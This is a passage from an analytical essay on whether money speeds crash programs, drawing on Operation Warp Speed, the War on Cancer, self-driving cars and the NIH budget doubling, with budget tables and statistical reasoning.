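Grants are a cheaper way than guaranteed purchases to fund vaccines that are unlikely to succeed. D'Souza and colleagues imagine two vaccines that each cost $1 billion to develop, one with a 50 percent chance of success and the other with a 10 percent chance. The company developing the second won't invest unless success would earn it $10 billion. A government that promises $10 billion for each successful vaccine should expect to pay $6 billion on average, but it could fund the development of both directly for $2 billion. Guaranteed purchases give companies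 a stronger reason to deliver, so the program used both methods.

### Pfizer, Moderna and the rest of the world

Pfizer was the exception because it took no US government money for development, trials or manufacturing, as Griffin and Armstrong (2020) reported in *Germany funded the development of Pfizer's COVID vaccine*. Its chief executive, Albert Bourla, said he wanted to "liberate our scientists from any bureaucracy". Germany gave Pfizer's partner BioNTech $445 million, but only in September, when the phase 3 trial was well under way.

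Pfizer did accept an advance order from the US government, which agreed in July to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the FDA authorized the vaccine. In exchange, Pfizer had to design its trial so that officials could compare the results with those of other vaccines. A policy analyst quoted in The Dispatch's *Does Operation Warp Speed Deserve Credit for Pfizer’s Success* argues that the order helped the company take on the risk of development. It may have helped a little, but Pfizer had been testing the vaccine in people since April and could expect strong demand worldwide.

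Moderna relied on the government much more than Pfizer did. FAS's *How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed* lists up to $483 million for Moderna's early trials, another $472 million for the later ones and up to $1.5 billion for manufacturing and delivery. The first award came in April, before the program had a name, and officials later made it part of the program. Moderna's chief executive called the program and its partner agency "instrumental to accelerating our progress", according to PolitiFact. He had good reason to praise the government, his largest customer, but D'Souza and colleagues also doubt that so small a company could have raised enough money quickly. The FDA authorized Moderna's vaccine a week after Pfizer's. Without federal money, Moderna's could have come months later, while Pfizer's would probably have arrived about when it did.

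Vaccines developed elsewhere also suggest that the American program did little to bring forward the first vaccine. Britain authorized the Pfizer vaccine on December 2, 2020. The United Arab Emirates registered a vaccine from the Chinese company Sinopharm, which had no American funding, on December 9, after a large trial there. Britain authorized the University of Oxford's vaccine on December 30, though Oxford's partner AstraZeneca did have American funding. Russia had approved Sputnik V in August, but before any large trial, so that date is little evidence of how fast a properly tested vaccine could arrive.

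The world could have had a vaccine by the end of 2020 even without mRNA research. Sinopharm's vaccine used killed virus, a method many decades old, and was ready within days of Pfizer's. It was less effective, however, so mRNA research did make the first vaccines better.

Agarwal and Gaule found that American and Chinese vaccine candidates were about two months faster on average than those from other countries, and suggested that programs such as Operation Warp Speed may explain this. This is weak evidence that the program saved time, because the two-month lead was in reaching the preclinical stage, near the beginning of development, and many American candidates got there without the program's money.

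### Ten times the expected effort

Agarwal and Gaule also estimated how much more research COVID-19 attracted than past patterns would predict. For 75 other diseases, they compared the number of new clinical trials with market size, which they based on deaths, with more weight on deaths in richer countries. A disease with a 1 percent larger market had about 0.43 percent more trials. At that rate, a disease expected to kill roughly 30 million people would have attracted about 150 trials in 2020. COVID-19 attracted 1,433, almost ten times as many. Under other assumptions about how deadly the virus was and how research responds to markets, the ratio ranges from 4 to 26.

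The total number of new trials worldwide rose by 38 percent in 2020, while trials for other diseases fell by less than 2 percent. This suggests that medical research had considerable spare capacity, at least for one emergency year. Public institutions such as universities and hospitals ran about 70 percent of the COVID-19 trials.

Extra effort can't explain the whole saving. If ten times the usual effort cut development from ten years to ten months, the elasticity of time would be about 1.1, and diminishing returns make a figure above 1 very unlikely. Calculating an elasticity from these figures is crude, because most of the trials tested treatments, not vaccines. Only about a quarter of the 222 vaccine candidates had entered human trials by the end of the year.

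### Too few doses

By January 31, 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses to the federal government, about a fifth of the 300 million it wanted. The official goal was to have only the first doses by January, but Moncef Slaoui, the program's scientific head, had talked in May 2020 about "a few hundred million doses" by the end of the year. The country received its 300 millionth dose around the end of April 2021.

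The contracts were more modest, but Pfizer still fell short. The NPR investigation *The U.S. Paid Billions To Get Enough COVID Vaccines Last Fall* (Michigan Public, 2021) reports that Pfizer's contract projected 40 million doses by the end of 2020. In late summer the company expected 50 million. By early December it had lowered its estimate to 22 million, and it released 16 million.

Most vaccine factories were already busy before the pandemic, and nobody had produced an mRNA vaccine commercially. Plants that fill and seal vials were scarce. One manufacturer waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week, because factories around the world were ordering the same things. A fire at an American plant delayed one raw material by 4 to 10 weeks, and an explosion forced a foreign plant to move production elsewhere. Paul Mango, a senior health official, recalled equipment that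 didn't work and pipes connected in the wrong direction.

The government tried to ease these shortages. It gave 18 supply contracts priority over other customers' orders, sped up visas for foreign technicians, and lent two factories 16 quality inspectors from the Defense Department. Army engineers supervised the expansion of several plants. Pfizer had kept its distance from this help, and the government had little right to check why the company was late. But companies that worked closely with the program had similar problems, so Pfizer's independence was probably not the main reason for its shortfall. Slaoui attributed the shortfall to the normal difficulties of making vaccines.

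Paying for production in advance therefore saved time but did not remove the bottleneck. More factories need more trained managers, vials and chemicals, and when every government expands production at once, extra money partly raises prices and lengthens the queue for these inputs. Larger orders in the spring of 2020 might have given suppliers time to expand. By December, extra money could do little to increase the winter's supply.

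### Treatments and tests

The government used many of the same methods for treatments, including parallel candidates, early manufacturing and shared trials, but with less money and looser coordination. By November 2020 the FDA had given emergency authorization to four treatments, though it had already withdrawn the one for the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine. Officials had the most hope for laboratory-made antibodies, which were fairly easy to manufacture and could both prevent and treat infection, but the virus soon mutated in ways that made them less effective.

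COVID-19 testing in the United States started more slowly than in South Korea. A federal program to speed up new tests eventually contributed to emergency authorizations for 32 products and to a supply of more than 840 million tests. D'Souza and colleagues call the overall record mixed and say it needs more research.

Treatments may have been a harder scientific problem than vaccines, but few people could have known this at the start. Before 2020, there was no licensed vaccine or effective drug against any coronavirus that infects humans, so judging by that record, the two would have seemed about equally hard. Treatments also received less money, so the comparison can't show whether difficulty or funding contributed more to their weaker results.

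Work on COVID-19 vaccines slowed after the emergency passed. Researchers developing a vaccine against all variants of the virus ran into delays that Operation Warp Speed's leaders could have cleared with a phone call. US Customs, for example, held up one group's monkeys, which delayed the start of its animal trial.

### What a day was worth

Operation Warp Speed officially cost about $18 billion, though some of its leaders put the cost at $26 billion to $30 billion. D'Souza and colleagues compare the official figure with estimated American losses of $26 billion a day from deaths, illness and lost output. On those figures, the program would pay for itself if it ended the pandemic 17 hours sooner.

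That comparison exaggerates the value of speed, because the losses did not stop when the first person received a vaccine. A better estimate in the same paper is that having the program's production capacity three months earlier was worth $390 billion to the United States, or about $4.3 billion a day. At that rate, the program needed to save a little over four days to cover its cost, and it very probably did.

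The same reasoning suggests the government spent too little. With about twice the capacity, the three months would have been worth $560 billion. Some economists urged the government in 2020 to spend $70 billion on 15 to 20 candidates. In the model, adding the twentieth vaccine raises the chance of at least one success by only 0.2 percentage points, but that increase is worth $2 billion if success is worth $1 trillion.

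Some of the benefit to Americans came at the expense of other countries. When factories can't meet the world's demand, a government that orders early gets its doses sooner partly because other countries get theirs later. Only extra production and faster development save time for the world as a whole.

Even so, extra spending did not need to save much time to justify its cost. With each day saved worth $4.3 billion, spending another $18 billion on a ten-month program would have been worthwhile even if the elasticity of time was only 0.02.

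## What the War on Cancer sped up and what it did not

The War on Cancer is the popular name for the expansion of American cancer research under the National Cancer Act of 1971. Its supporters took Apollo as their model. In December 1969, five months after the first Moon landing, a committee founded by the health lobbyist Mary Lasker bought full-page newspaper advertisements telling President Nixon that he could cure cancer. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars*, the advertisements quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of chemotherapy for childhood leukemia, who believed that a cure was very close and that the country lacked only the will, money and planning that had put a man on the Moon.

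### Who promised a cure, and who objected

In 1970 a US House resolution, *H. Res. 1087*, called for a national commitment to cure and control cancer "within this decade". In January 1971 Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million and for the kind of effort that had split the atom and reached the Moon. A month later the cancer doctor John Burchenal told ABC News that the situation had never been "quite so ready to pop". In a Retro Report documentary, another cancer doctor, Otis Brawley, recalls predictions that cancer would be solved by the US bicentennial in 1976.

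The act set no such date. It grew out of a report by a panel of consultants to the Senate, which Rettig's history *Cancer Crusade* describes. The panel thought recent discoveries had opened up promising areas of research but acknowledged that scientists did not fully understand the nature of cancer. Its chairman, Benno Schmidt, said more bluntly in a 1995 interview quoted by Memorial Sloan Kettering that nobody had known what cancer or Alzheimer's disease was, and that curing them would first require basic research.

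Some scientists warned at the time that too little was known about cancer for a crash program to find a cure. Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia University's Institute of Cancer Research, compared an all-out search to attempting a Moon landing "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity". James Shannon, a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), wanted the extra money to go to basic research. He also opposed Lasker's plan to make the National Cancer Institute an agency independent of the NIH, like NASA. Many university researchers opposed the plan too, but they depended on NIH grants and had an interest in protecting the agency. Spiegelman's warning is more persuasive because his institute stood to gain from a surge in cancer funding.

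Congress compromised by leaving the institute inside the NIH but letting it send its budget requests straight to the White House. Nixon signed the act on December 23, 1971. *50 years ago this week President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act* (Emanuel, 2021) includes a recording in which Lasker remembered that many guests at the ceremony "had done their utmost to defeat the bill" and were taking credit for it.

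### A surge much smaller than Apollo

Senator Ralph Yarborough, who had proposed the panel, complained in 1970 that Americans spent more on ballpoint pens than their government spent on cancer research. The figures below show how the institute's budget changed. The first comes from Rettig and the rest from the National Cancer Institute's *Comparison of the Professional Judgment Budget, President’s Budget, and Enacted Appropriations*. The figures in the last column are adjusted for consumer prices.

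| Fiscal year | Budget at the time | Budget in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | $0.23 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 1977 | $0.82 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 1983 | $0.99 billion | $3.2 billion |
| 1990 | $1.66 billion | $4.1 billion |
| 1998 | $2.55 billion | $5.0 billion |
| 2003 | $4.62 billion | $8.1 billion |
| 2015 | $4.95 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 2023 | $7.32 billion | $7.7 billion |
| 2026 | $7.35 billion | about $7.1 billion |

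The budget grew 2.4-fold between 1971 and 1977, then lost about a quarter of its value by 1983. Spending far outpaced inflation in the first half of the 1970s, although the National Library of Medicine says that spending under the act barely kept up with inflation during the decade. The second large rise came between 1998 and 2003, when Congress doubled the budget of the whole NIH. Research costs have since risen faster than consumer prices, and the National Cancer Institute calculates that its money bought 13 percent less research in 2023 than in 2003.

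The Senate panel had asked for $800 million to $1 billion a year by 1976. The institute received $815 million in 1977, but prices had risen by half since 1971, so this was worth only $545 million in 1971 dollars. After inflation, the program got between half and two-thirds of the yearly budget its planners wanted, which made it a fairer test of a crash program than fusion research ever was.

Comparing the War on Cancer with Apollo was always misleading, because it never came near Apollo's rate of spending, even though companies, charities and other governments also paid for cancer research. Over the 49 years from 1977 through 2025, the National Cancer Institute received about $289 billion in 2025 dollars, almost exactly Dreier's estimate of what Apollo had cost in the eight years to the first landing.

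### Deaths and survival

In 1971 cancer killed about 199 of every 100,000 Americans, adjusted for changes in the population's age. The rate rose to about 215 in 1991 and then fell to 141 by 2023. *Cancer statistics, 2026*, the American Cancer Society's yearly review (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026), reports a 34 percent fall from the peak. The fall from 1971 is 29 percent, and the rate did not return to its 1971 level until about 2000.

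The same review estimates that 4.8 million fewer Americans died of cancer through 2023 than would have died if the death rate had stayed at its peak. Many of those people would have avoided cancer or survived it without the act, so the estimate doesn't measure how many lives the act saved.

After allowing for deaths from other causes, 49 percent of people diagnosed with cancer in the mid-1970s survived at least five years. That share rose to 63 percent for people diagnosed in the mid-1990s and 70 percent for those diagnosed between 2015 and 2021. But earlier diagnosis can raise five-year survival without helping anyone live longer. Suppose a tumor will kill a patient in 2030 whatever doctors do. If symptoms lead to a diagnosis in 2027, the patient dies within five years, but if a scan finds the same tumor in 2024, the patient counts as a five-year survivor.

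Screening also finds tumors that would never have caused harm. If 50 of 100 patients survive and screening adds 50 people with harmless tumors, then 100 of 150 patients survive. The survival rate rises from 50 to 67 percent, although no more lives are saved. These two effects probably account for much of the rise in prostate cancer survival, from 68 percent in the mid-1970s to 97 percent in the mid-1990s, because a new blood test led to a surge in diagnoses of men without symptoms.

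Siegel and colleagues therefore consider death rates a better measure of progress. They also describe survival gains that screening can't easily explain. Survival with myeloma, a blood cancer, rose from 32 percent in the mid-1990s to 62 percent, and survival with melanoma that had already spread to distant organs rose from 16 to 35 percent. New drugs account for much of both gains. Deaths from leukemia and from kidney cancer have fallen even though more people get these diseases.

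Survival was already rising before the act. Rettig reports that about one patient in four lived five years in the late 1940s and one in three by the late 1950s. From then until the mid-1970s, survival rose by about 9 percentage points per decade. It rose by 7 points per decade over the next twenty years and has risen by about 3 points per decade since. Doctors may have dealt with the easier cancers first, and the older figures may not be strictly comparable, so this doesn't prove that the surge failed. But anyone who thinks the surge sped up progress needs to explain why survival rose more slowly afterward.

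### The case that the country was losing

John Bailar, a statistician who had worked at the National Cancer Institute, became the best-known critic of the War on Cancer. In *Progress Against Cancer?* (1986), he and Elaine Smith reported that the age-adjusted cancer death rate had risen by almost 9 percent between 1962 and 1982. They called the long effort to improve treatment a qualified failure and wanted more research on prevention. In *Cancer Undefeated* (1997), Bailar and Heather Gornik found that the rate had started to fall but was still 6 percent higher in 1994 than in 1970.

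The critics were right about the record up to then. The fall in the death rate since 1991 has weakened their case against treatment but strengthened their case for prevention. Goddard and colleagues (2024), a team led from the National Cancer Institute, estimated how many deaths from five common cancers were averted by prevention, screening and treatment between 1975 and 2020. Of 5.94 million averted deaths, they credited 3.45 million to less smoking, about 1.3 million to screening and about 1.2 million to better treatment. Treatment's share would probably be larger if they had included leukemia, lymphoma and testicular cancer, and it varies greatly between cancers. Siegel and colleagues cite a study that credits treatment with three-quarters of the progress against breast cancer, where the death rate has fallen by 44 percent since 1989.

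The share of Americans who smoke fell from 42 percent in 1964 to 11 percent in 2023. Very little of that fall can have come from the research surge, because scientists already knew by 1971 that smoking caused lung cancer. Some health officials had complained since the 1950s that the government spent too much on cancer research and too little on measures such as anti-smoking campaigns. In hindsight they had a good point, because a crash program against smoking would have needed no new biology and could have started at once.

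### Treatments that came out of the surge

The surge probably sped up some treatments, especially those researchers had already begun to develop. Cisplatin is a likely example. Scientists discovered in the 1960s that this platinum compound could stop tumors growing in mice, and the National Cancer Institute sponsored early trials in patients in the 1970s. Doctors at Indiana University combined it with two older drugs to treat testicular cancer in 1974, and the FDA approved it in 1978. Five-year survival for the disease rose from 83 percent in the mid-1970s to 96 percent in the mid-1990s.

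The institute had been searching for such drugs long before the act. By 1957 it was spending almost half its budget on testing thousands of chemicals, the kind of search Scherer modeled. The program's first director predicted that a complete cure was "almost sure to follow". By the 1980s, the search had produced about thirty drugs, which helped many patients, especially children, but cured only some cancers.

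Other benefits took decades to reach patients. The surge helped the institute expand a program, begun in the mid-1960s, on viruses that cause cancer. Most human cancers turned out not to come from viruses, but the research helped scientists identify oncogenes, genes that can turn a normal cell cancerous. In a statement published by the Cancer History Project, Frank Rauscher, who directed the institute from 1972 to 1976, called this possibly one of the program's most important legacies. He was praising his own program, but many later cancer drugs work by blocking the products of such genes.

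Imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukemia, shows how long this could take. In 1976 researchers showed that a cancer gene carried by a chicken virus had come from normal cells. During the 1980s, others identified the faulty gene that drives this leukemia. Chemists then had to find a molecule that would block the protein made by that gene. The FDA approved imatinib in 2001, thirty years after the act. Five-year survival with the disease has risen from 22 percent in the mid-1970s to 70 percent, largely because of imatinib and similar drugs.

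### Why there was no cure by 1976

More money could have put teams to work on more types of cancer and enrolled patients in trials faster, but it could not have produced a cure by 1976. Cancer is many diseases, researchers did not yet understand the biology they needed, and trials took too long.

Rettig counts nearly one hundred varieties of cancer. Scherer's sponsor needs only one of ten approaches to work, but a sponsor who promises to cure cancer must succeed against every variety. If each of a hundred cancers independently had a 90 percent chance of a cure by the deadline, the chance of curing them all would be about 1 in 38,000. The sponsor could still expect to cure 90 of them, so the number of diseases is a better explanation for the failure to conquer cancer as a whole than for why most individual cancers remained so deadly. Money can also do more about this problem than about the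 others, because a team studying leukemia doesn't have to wait for one studying breast cancer. Divided equally, the 1977 budget came to about $43 million for each variety in 2025 dollars.

The missing biology better explains the slow progress against individual cancers. In 1972, chemists could not have blocked a protein that nobody had discovered, whatever their budget. With more money, more laboratories could have looked for the genes behind cancer, and they might have found some of them years earlier. But researchers would still have had to make several discoveries in order, without knowing in advance which ones they needed.

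Nixon signed the act four and a half years before the July 1976 deadline. Even if doctors had begun a clinical trial of a perfect cure that day, they could not have shown by the deadline that patients survived for five years.

Money can shorten the time it takes to enroll patients in a trial, but not the time doctors must follow them. Suppose a trial needs 1,000 patients and follows each for five years. It takes ten years if hospitals enroll 200 patients a year, and six if they enroll 1,000 a year. Enrolling patients five times as fast cuts the total by 40 percent, and even with instant enrollment the trial would still take five years.

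This limit matters less for the deadliest cancers. In the mid-1990s only 2 percent of people whose lung cancer had spread to distant organs lived five years, so a drug that worked well could show a difference within a year or two. Trials take much longer for cancers caught early, because most patients survive for years with or without a new treatment.

### The Cancer Moonshot

The Cancer Moonshot, which the Obama administration launched in 2016, took its name from Apollo but added little money. According to the National Cancer Institute, it made up about 4 percent of the institute's budget from 2017 through 2023. D'Souza and colleagues note that commentators have criticized it for failing to find a notable cure. The effect of such a small increase would be hard to detect in death rates even if all the money were well spent, so the Moonshot provides almost no evidence of what a real crash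 program could do.

In 2022 President Biden relaunched the Cancer Moonshot with a measurable goal of halving the cancer death rate in 25 years. The rate has fallen by about 1.5 percent a year since 2001. At that pace it would fall by 31 percent in 25 years, but halving it would take a fall of about 2.7 percent a year.

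## Why self-driving cars came later than promised

The engineers who promised self-driving cars already had prototypes that could drive in traffic, whereas campaigners promised a cure for cancer before anyone understood the disease. Nearly all of the engineers still missed their dates. Most of the delay came in turning the prototypes into reliable products, the stage where D'Souza and colleagues expect a crash program to help most.

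### From a desert race to an investment boom

In March 2004 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, offered $1 million to the first team whose vehicle could drive itself across 142 miles of desert within ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started and none finished. The best covered 7.5 miles (DARPA 2014). In October 2005 five vehicles completed a similar course, and in 2007 six of eleven completed the Urban Challenge, a course through a mock town with moving traffic. The winners of the two later races received $2 million each. Such fast progress on so little money probably made the rest of the problem look easier than it was.

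Google started its project in 2009 and hired people from the winning teams. By October 2010, its eight cars had driven more than 140,000 miles with a little human help, but only slightly more than 1,000 miles without any, according to Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute (2010).

Other companies invested mostly after 2014. Brookings counted more than 160 deals worth about $80 billion between August 2014 and June 2017. That total includes takeovers, which pay a company's previous owners and don't fund research. *Apple and Its Rivals Have Spent $16 Billion on Self-Driving Cars*, from about 2020, gives a much narrower estimate that covers only development spending by 30 companies. About half of that spending was by Uber, General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, and Waymo, which grew out of Google's project.

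The best-known figure for the money put into self-driving cars is $100 billion by 2021. The Week's *Tech leaders promised we'd be riding in driverless vehicles by now* describes it as spending by car and technology companies, while The Conversation calls it venture capital. McKinsey's *The road ahead for mobility investment* puts all disclosed investment in autonomous technology from 2010 to mid-2025 at $231 billion. That total is not far below the cost of Apollo, but the amount spent on engineering before the first driverless taxis was probably closer to $16 billion.

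### The promised dates

Sebastian Thrun, who founded Google's self-driving car project, said in 2010 that deployment was more than eight years away, according to Robohub's *Google’ self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010). Later promises were bolder. *Google's Self-Driving Cars Made Legal In California* (Jackson, 2012) reports the hopes of Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, and Fortune (2015) reports those of Chris Urmson, who then ran the project. Gulf News' *The costly pursuit of self-driving cars continues* reports promises by Elon Musk and Lyft, and The Detroit Bureau recounts what several carmakers said at a trade show.

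| Who | Year made | Promise | Promised for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrun, Google | 2010 | Deployment | After 2018 | Driverless taxis open to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Brin, Google | 2012 | Self-driving cars on public streets | 2017 | About three years late |
| Urmson, Google | 2015 | A self-driving car for sale | 2019 | Waymo sells rides, not cars |
| Musk, Tesla | 2015 | Fully functional self-driving cars | 2017 | Missed; Tesla launched a robotaxi service in 2025 |
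| Ford | 2016 | Driverless cars for ride-hailing | 2021 | Missed; its partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| General Motors | 2017 | Robotaxis in large cities | 2019 | Cruise opened in San Francisco in 2022; GM stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024 |
| Several carmakers | About 2017 | Self-driving models | 2021 or 2022 | Missed |
| Lyft | 2021 | Driverless rides on some streets | 2023 | Waymo and Cruise offered them by then |

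Between 2010 and 2015, the promised wait for self-driving cars fell from more than eight years to five, then four, then two. These are only a few remarks by different people, but they suggest that excitement led people to shorten their forecasts faster than engineering progress justified. The speakers also had cars to sell, investors to attract or engineers to recruit. Most car executives in 2015 still thought, more accurately, that a commercial self-driving car was a decade or more away.

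### What has arrived

A driverless taxi service has been open to the public within a limited area since October 2020, when Waymo launched one in the suburbs of Phoenix, which have wide streets, few pedestrians and almost no rain. Nobody yet sells a car that can drive itself anywhere a person can drive, which is usually what people mean when they say that self-driving cars never came.

Waymo has since expanded to much harder places. By March 2026 it was giving 500,000 paid rides a week, twice as many as in April 2025 (InsideEVs, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*). In September it reached 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It had about 4,000 cars in October and, according to people familiar with its plans, intends to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

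Self-driving cars still need some human help. In California, remote staff assisted a car about once every 200 miles in the third quarter of 2026, according to state regulators' figures analyzed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo also stopped using freeways for more than two months that year.

Waymo's competitors in the United States are smaller. Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat, and Amazon's Zoox began offering free rides in Las Vegas that September. Fortune (2026) described both companies in February as still trying to catch up with Waymo. Baidu's service in China is comparable in size to Waymo's. In October 2025 Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week, as many as Waymo had given that April.

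Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on the streets where they operate. Waymo reports that over 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82 percent fewer crashes that injured someone and 95 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death. Waymo made this comparison itself, but insurance claims, which insurers have their own reasons to count carefully, show a similar difference. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92 percent fewer injury claims than the average human driver and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

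### Problems that appear one layer at a time

Around 2014, Waymo's engineers discovered that spring blossoms made their cars brake hesitantly. So did soap bubbles and road flares. A cyclist in Austin confused one car by rocking back and forth at a red light, and Volvo's engineers in Australia struggled to predict how kangaroos would jump. Engineers can fix such problems once they know about them, but they usually find out only after a car encounters one.

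Gulf News quotes Nathaniel Fairfield, a Waymo engineer who had worked on the project since 2009, as saying "you have to peel back every layer before you can see the next layer". For example, engineers can't learn how a car responds to a police officer waving it through a red light until it handles ordinary junctions well enough to drive in heavy traffic.

Money can speed up part of this. Suppose a car must get through five layers of problems, that engineers need a million miles of driving to find the problems in each layer, and that they then need six months to fix them and check the result. If each car drives 100 miles a day, the work takes:

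| Cars | Driving per layer | Fixing per layer | Total for five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 years | 0.5 years | 16 years |
| 100 | 0.27 years | 0.5 years | 3.9 years |
| 1,000 | 0.03 years | 0.5 years | 2.6 years |

The elasticity is about 0.6 for the first tenfold increase in cars and less than 0.2 for the second. No fleet could finish in under two and a half years. The real numbers are unknown. The later layers probably need far more driving than the early ones because their problems are rarer.

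Google's fleet was small when its leaders made their boldest promises. It had 55 cars in early 2016 and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously since 2009. In the summer of 2026, Waymo's cars covered that distance in California every four days. A larger fleet might have found many problems sooner, but each car needed a paid driver ready to take over, and software then could learn less from recorded drives than today's can.

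### How many miles show that a car is safe

Fatal crashes are rare, so it takes an enormous amount of driving to show that a car causes fewer of them than people do. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report from 2016, worked out how much. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a self-driving car has the same death rate *r* per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)^n. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives

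n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) = 275 million miles

A fleet that drives this far without a death has therefore shown, with 95 percent confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If one person dies along the way, the fleet must drive about 435 million miles to show the same.

A fleet usually needs to drive further to be fairly sure of proving that it is safer. The table gives the distance a fleet would have to drive for at least an 80 percent chance of passing a test at 95 percent confidence. The 100 cars in the third column drive day and night at 25 miles per hour, as Kalra and Paddock assumed. The 4,000 cars each drive 170 miles a day, roughly as far as Waymo's cars do in California.

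| True death rate | Miles needed | 100 cars | 4,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 275 million | 12.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 80 percent below human drivers | about 580 million | 26 years | 2.3 years |
| 50 percent below | about 1.8 billion | 81 years | 7 years |
| 20 percent below | about 11 billion | 518 years | 46 years |

(The figures for 80 and 50 percent use exact probabilities, because Kalra and Paddock's approximation is unreliable when a test involves only a few deaths.)

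Test miles can be divided among cars without loss, so doubling the number of cars halves the time this part of the work takes, an elasticity of 1. A much safer car needs less testing than a slightly safer one, so a developer can save more time by improving the car than by buying a few more cars.

Even Waymo's 270 million miles aren't enough to settle the question from deaths alone, since human drivers at the 2013 rate would have had only about three deaths over that distance. Serious injuries are far more common, so they can be compared much sooner. By Waymo's figures through December 2025, its cars were in 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have been in about 38 over the same distance. That is very strong evidence about serious crashes overall, and it would be surprising if deaths did not follow the same pattern. However, the evidence covers only the kinds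 of roads on which Waymo had driven enough, and a death rate for city streets may not hold on freeways.

The need for statistical proof can't explain why the first service came as late as 2020. Waymo (2023) announced its first million driverless miles more than two years after it opened in Phoenix. The company started in an easy place, with far too few driverless miles to estimate a death rate, and gathered the evidence while carrying passengers. It had 22 million miles by June 2024, according to Waymo (2024), and twelve times as many two years later. The need for proof probably did more to slow expansion into new cities, because a company with a few hundred cars had to be careful about risks it could not yet measure.

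Simulation lets a company shorten more of the wait by spending money. Engineers can take a near miss from the road, replay it thousands of times with small changes, such as a faster pedestrian or a wetter road, and test a fix overnight. They can run as many of these tests at once as they can pay for. But simulated pedestrians behave according to programmers' assumptions or past recordings, so simulation is better at checking fixes than at discovering unexpected problems, such as cars' trouble with blossoms. Kalra and Paddock recommended using it alongside road tests and still expected uncertainty to remain when the public started riding.

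### What the money bought

The investment boom probably did little to bring forward the first driverless taxi. Google started its project about five years before the boom and took no outside investment in it until March 2020, seven months before the Phoenix service opened. Thrun's forecast of "more than eight years", made before the boom, was also about right, but it would have been just as right if the taxis had come in 2030.

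Rival companies sped up progress less than Scherer's model of independent attempts would suggest. Every team had to solve much the same series of problems, and companies rarely shared what their cars had encountered, so a tenth company mostly repeated the work of the first nine. Uber hired 40 robotics experts from Carnegie Mellon and bought a self-driving truck company for $680 million in stock. One of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and in 2020 Uber gave up its self-driving unit to a competitor.

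Cruise is better evidence that money can save time. It was founded in 2013 and was giving the public driverless rides in San Francisco nine years later, while Google's project took eleven years to do so on the much easier streets around Phoenix. Cruise had a leader to follow, so General Motors' money doesn't explain the whole difference. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. California suspended Cruise's permits, the company never recovered, and General Motors stopped paying for robotaxis 14 months later. That outcome was worse than the delay Seamans had feared from rushing Apollo.

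Some people in the industry think money mattered much more. All About Industries quotes Philipp Kampshoff, a senior partner at McKinsey, as attributing the "extremely fast pace of innovation" to money from outside the car industry. But the $850 billion he was describing also went to electric cars and ride-sharing, and he did not estimate when robotaxis would have come without it.

He is more convincing about the years since 2020. Once the technology worked, Waymo could add cars, depots and cities at the same time, but it needed a lot of capital to do so. In February 2026 it raised $16 billion in a single round, as much as 30 companies together had spent on development by about 2020. Its rides grew from fewer than 1 million in 2023 to 4 million in 2024, according to Contrary Research, and at its March 2026 pace it would give 26 million a year. Without investors willing to lose money for years,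 Waymo would probably not yet operate in most of its cities.

Even at this stage, adding cars doesn't always increase service. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo drove 18 percent more miles in California than in the second quarter but gave 3 percent fewer rides, and it drove nearly half of its miles that quarter without a passenger.

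## What the doubling of the NIH budget bought

Waymo added cars after its technology worked, but a crash program usually has to expand the research itself. The budget of the NIH, the world's largest public funder of medical research, rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, and then stopped growing.

### Close to a natural experiment

The doubling of the NIH budget was close to a natural experiment, in which something changes for reasons unrelated to the outcome that researchers want to study. Its size and timing depended more on politics than on any scientific breakthrough. A coalition in Congress wanted to double the budget over ten years, and the Clinton administration chose five.

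Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, studied the doubling as a warning for other fields. They put the increase at 66 percent after adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research, or 76 percent after adjusting for consumer prices, compared with 40 percent over the previous decade. Growth then slowed to 3 percent in 2004 and to zero by 2007, when the budget bought 10.9 percent less research than it had in 2004. According to The Finch and Pea's *All trace of the doubled NIH budget has vanished* (2013), the budget by 2013 was lower than if it had kept growing at its old rate of 3.3 percent a year after inflation, so the surge brought money forward without permanently raising the budget.

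The doubling of the NIH budget helps show whether a research system can turn a sudden increase in money into a similar increase in research. Like federal energy research in the 1970s, the NIH had no single goal, so the doubling can't show whether money brings a goal sooner.

### Few signs of extra papers

In *Is the NIH budget saturated?*, the physiologist Frederick Sachs looked for a jump in the number of scientific papers. He counted papers under keywords such as "biology" and "neuron", and compared American laboratories with those in other countries, where budgets had not doubled. American output rose steadily, without a jump during the doubling or a fall after it. The number of papers on neurons grew by 2.9 percent a year from 1996 to 1999 and by 3.6 percent a year from 1999 to 2005. By 2005 there were only about 4 percent more papers than the earlier trend would have produced.

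The NIH paid for only about 28 percent of American medical research in 2008, so these counts understate any change in the laboratories it funded. But if laboratories producing 28 percent of the papers had raised their output by half, the total would have risen by 14 percent, which Sachs would probably have noticed.

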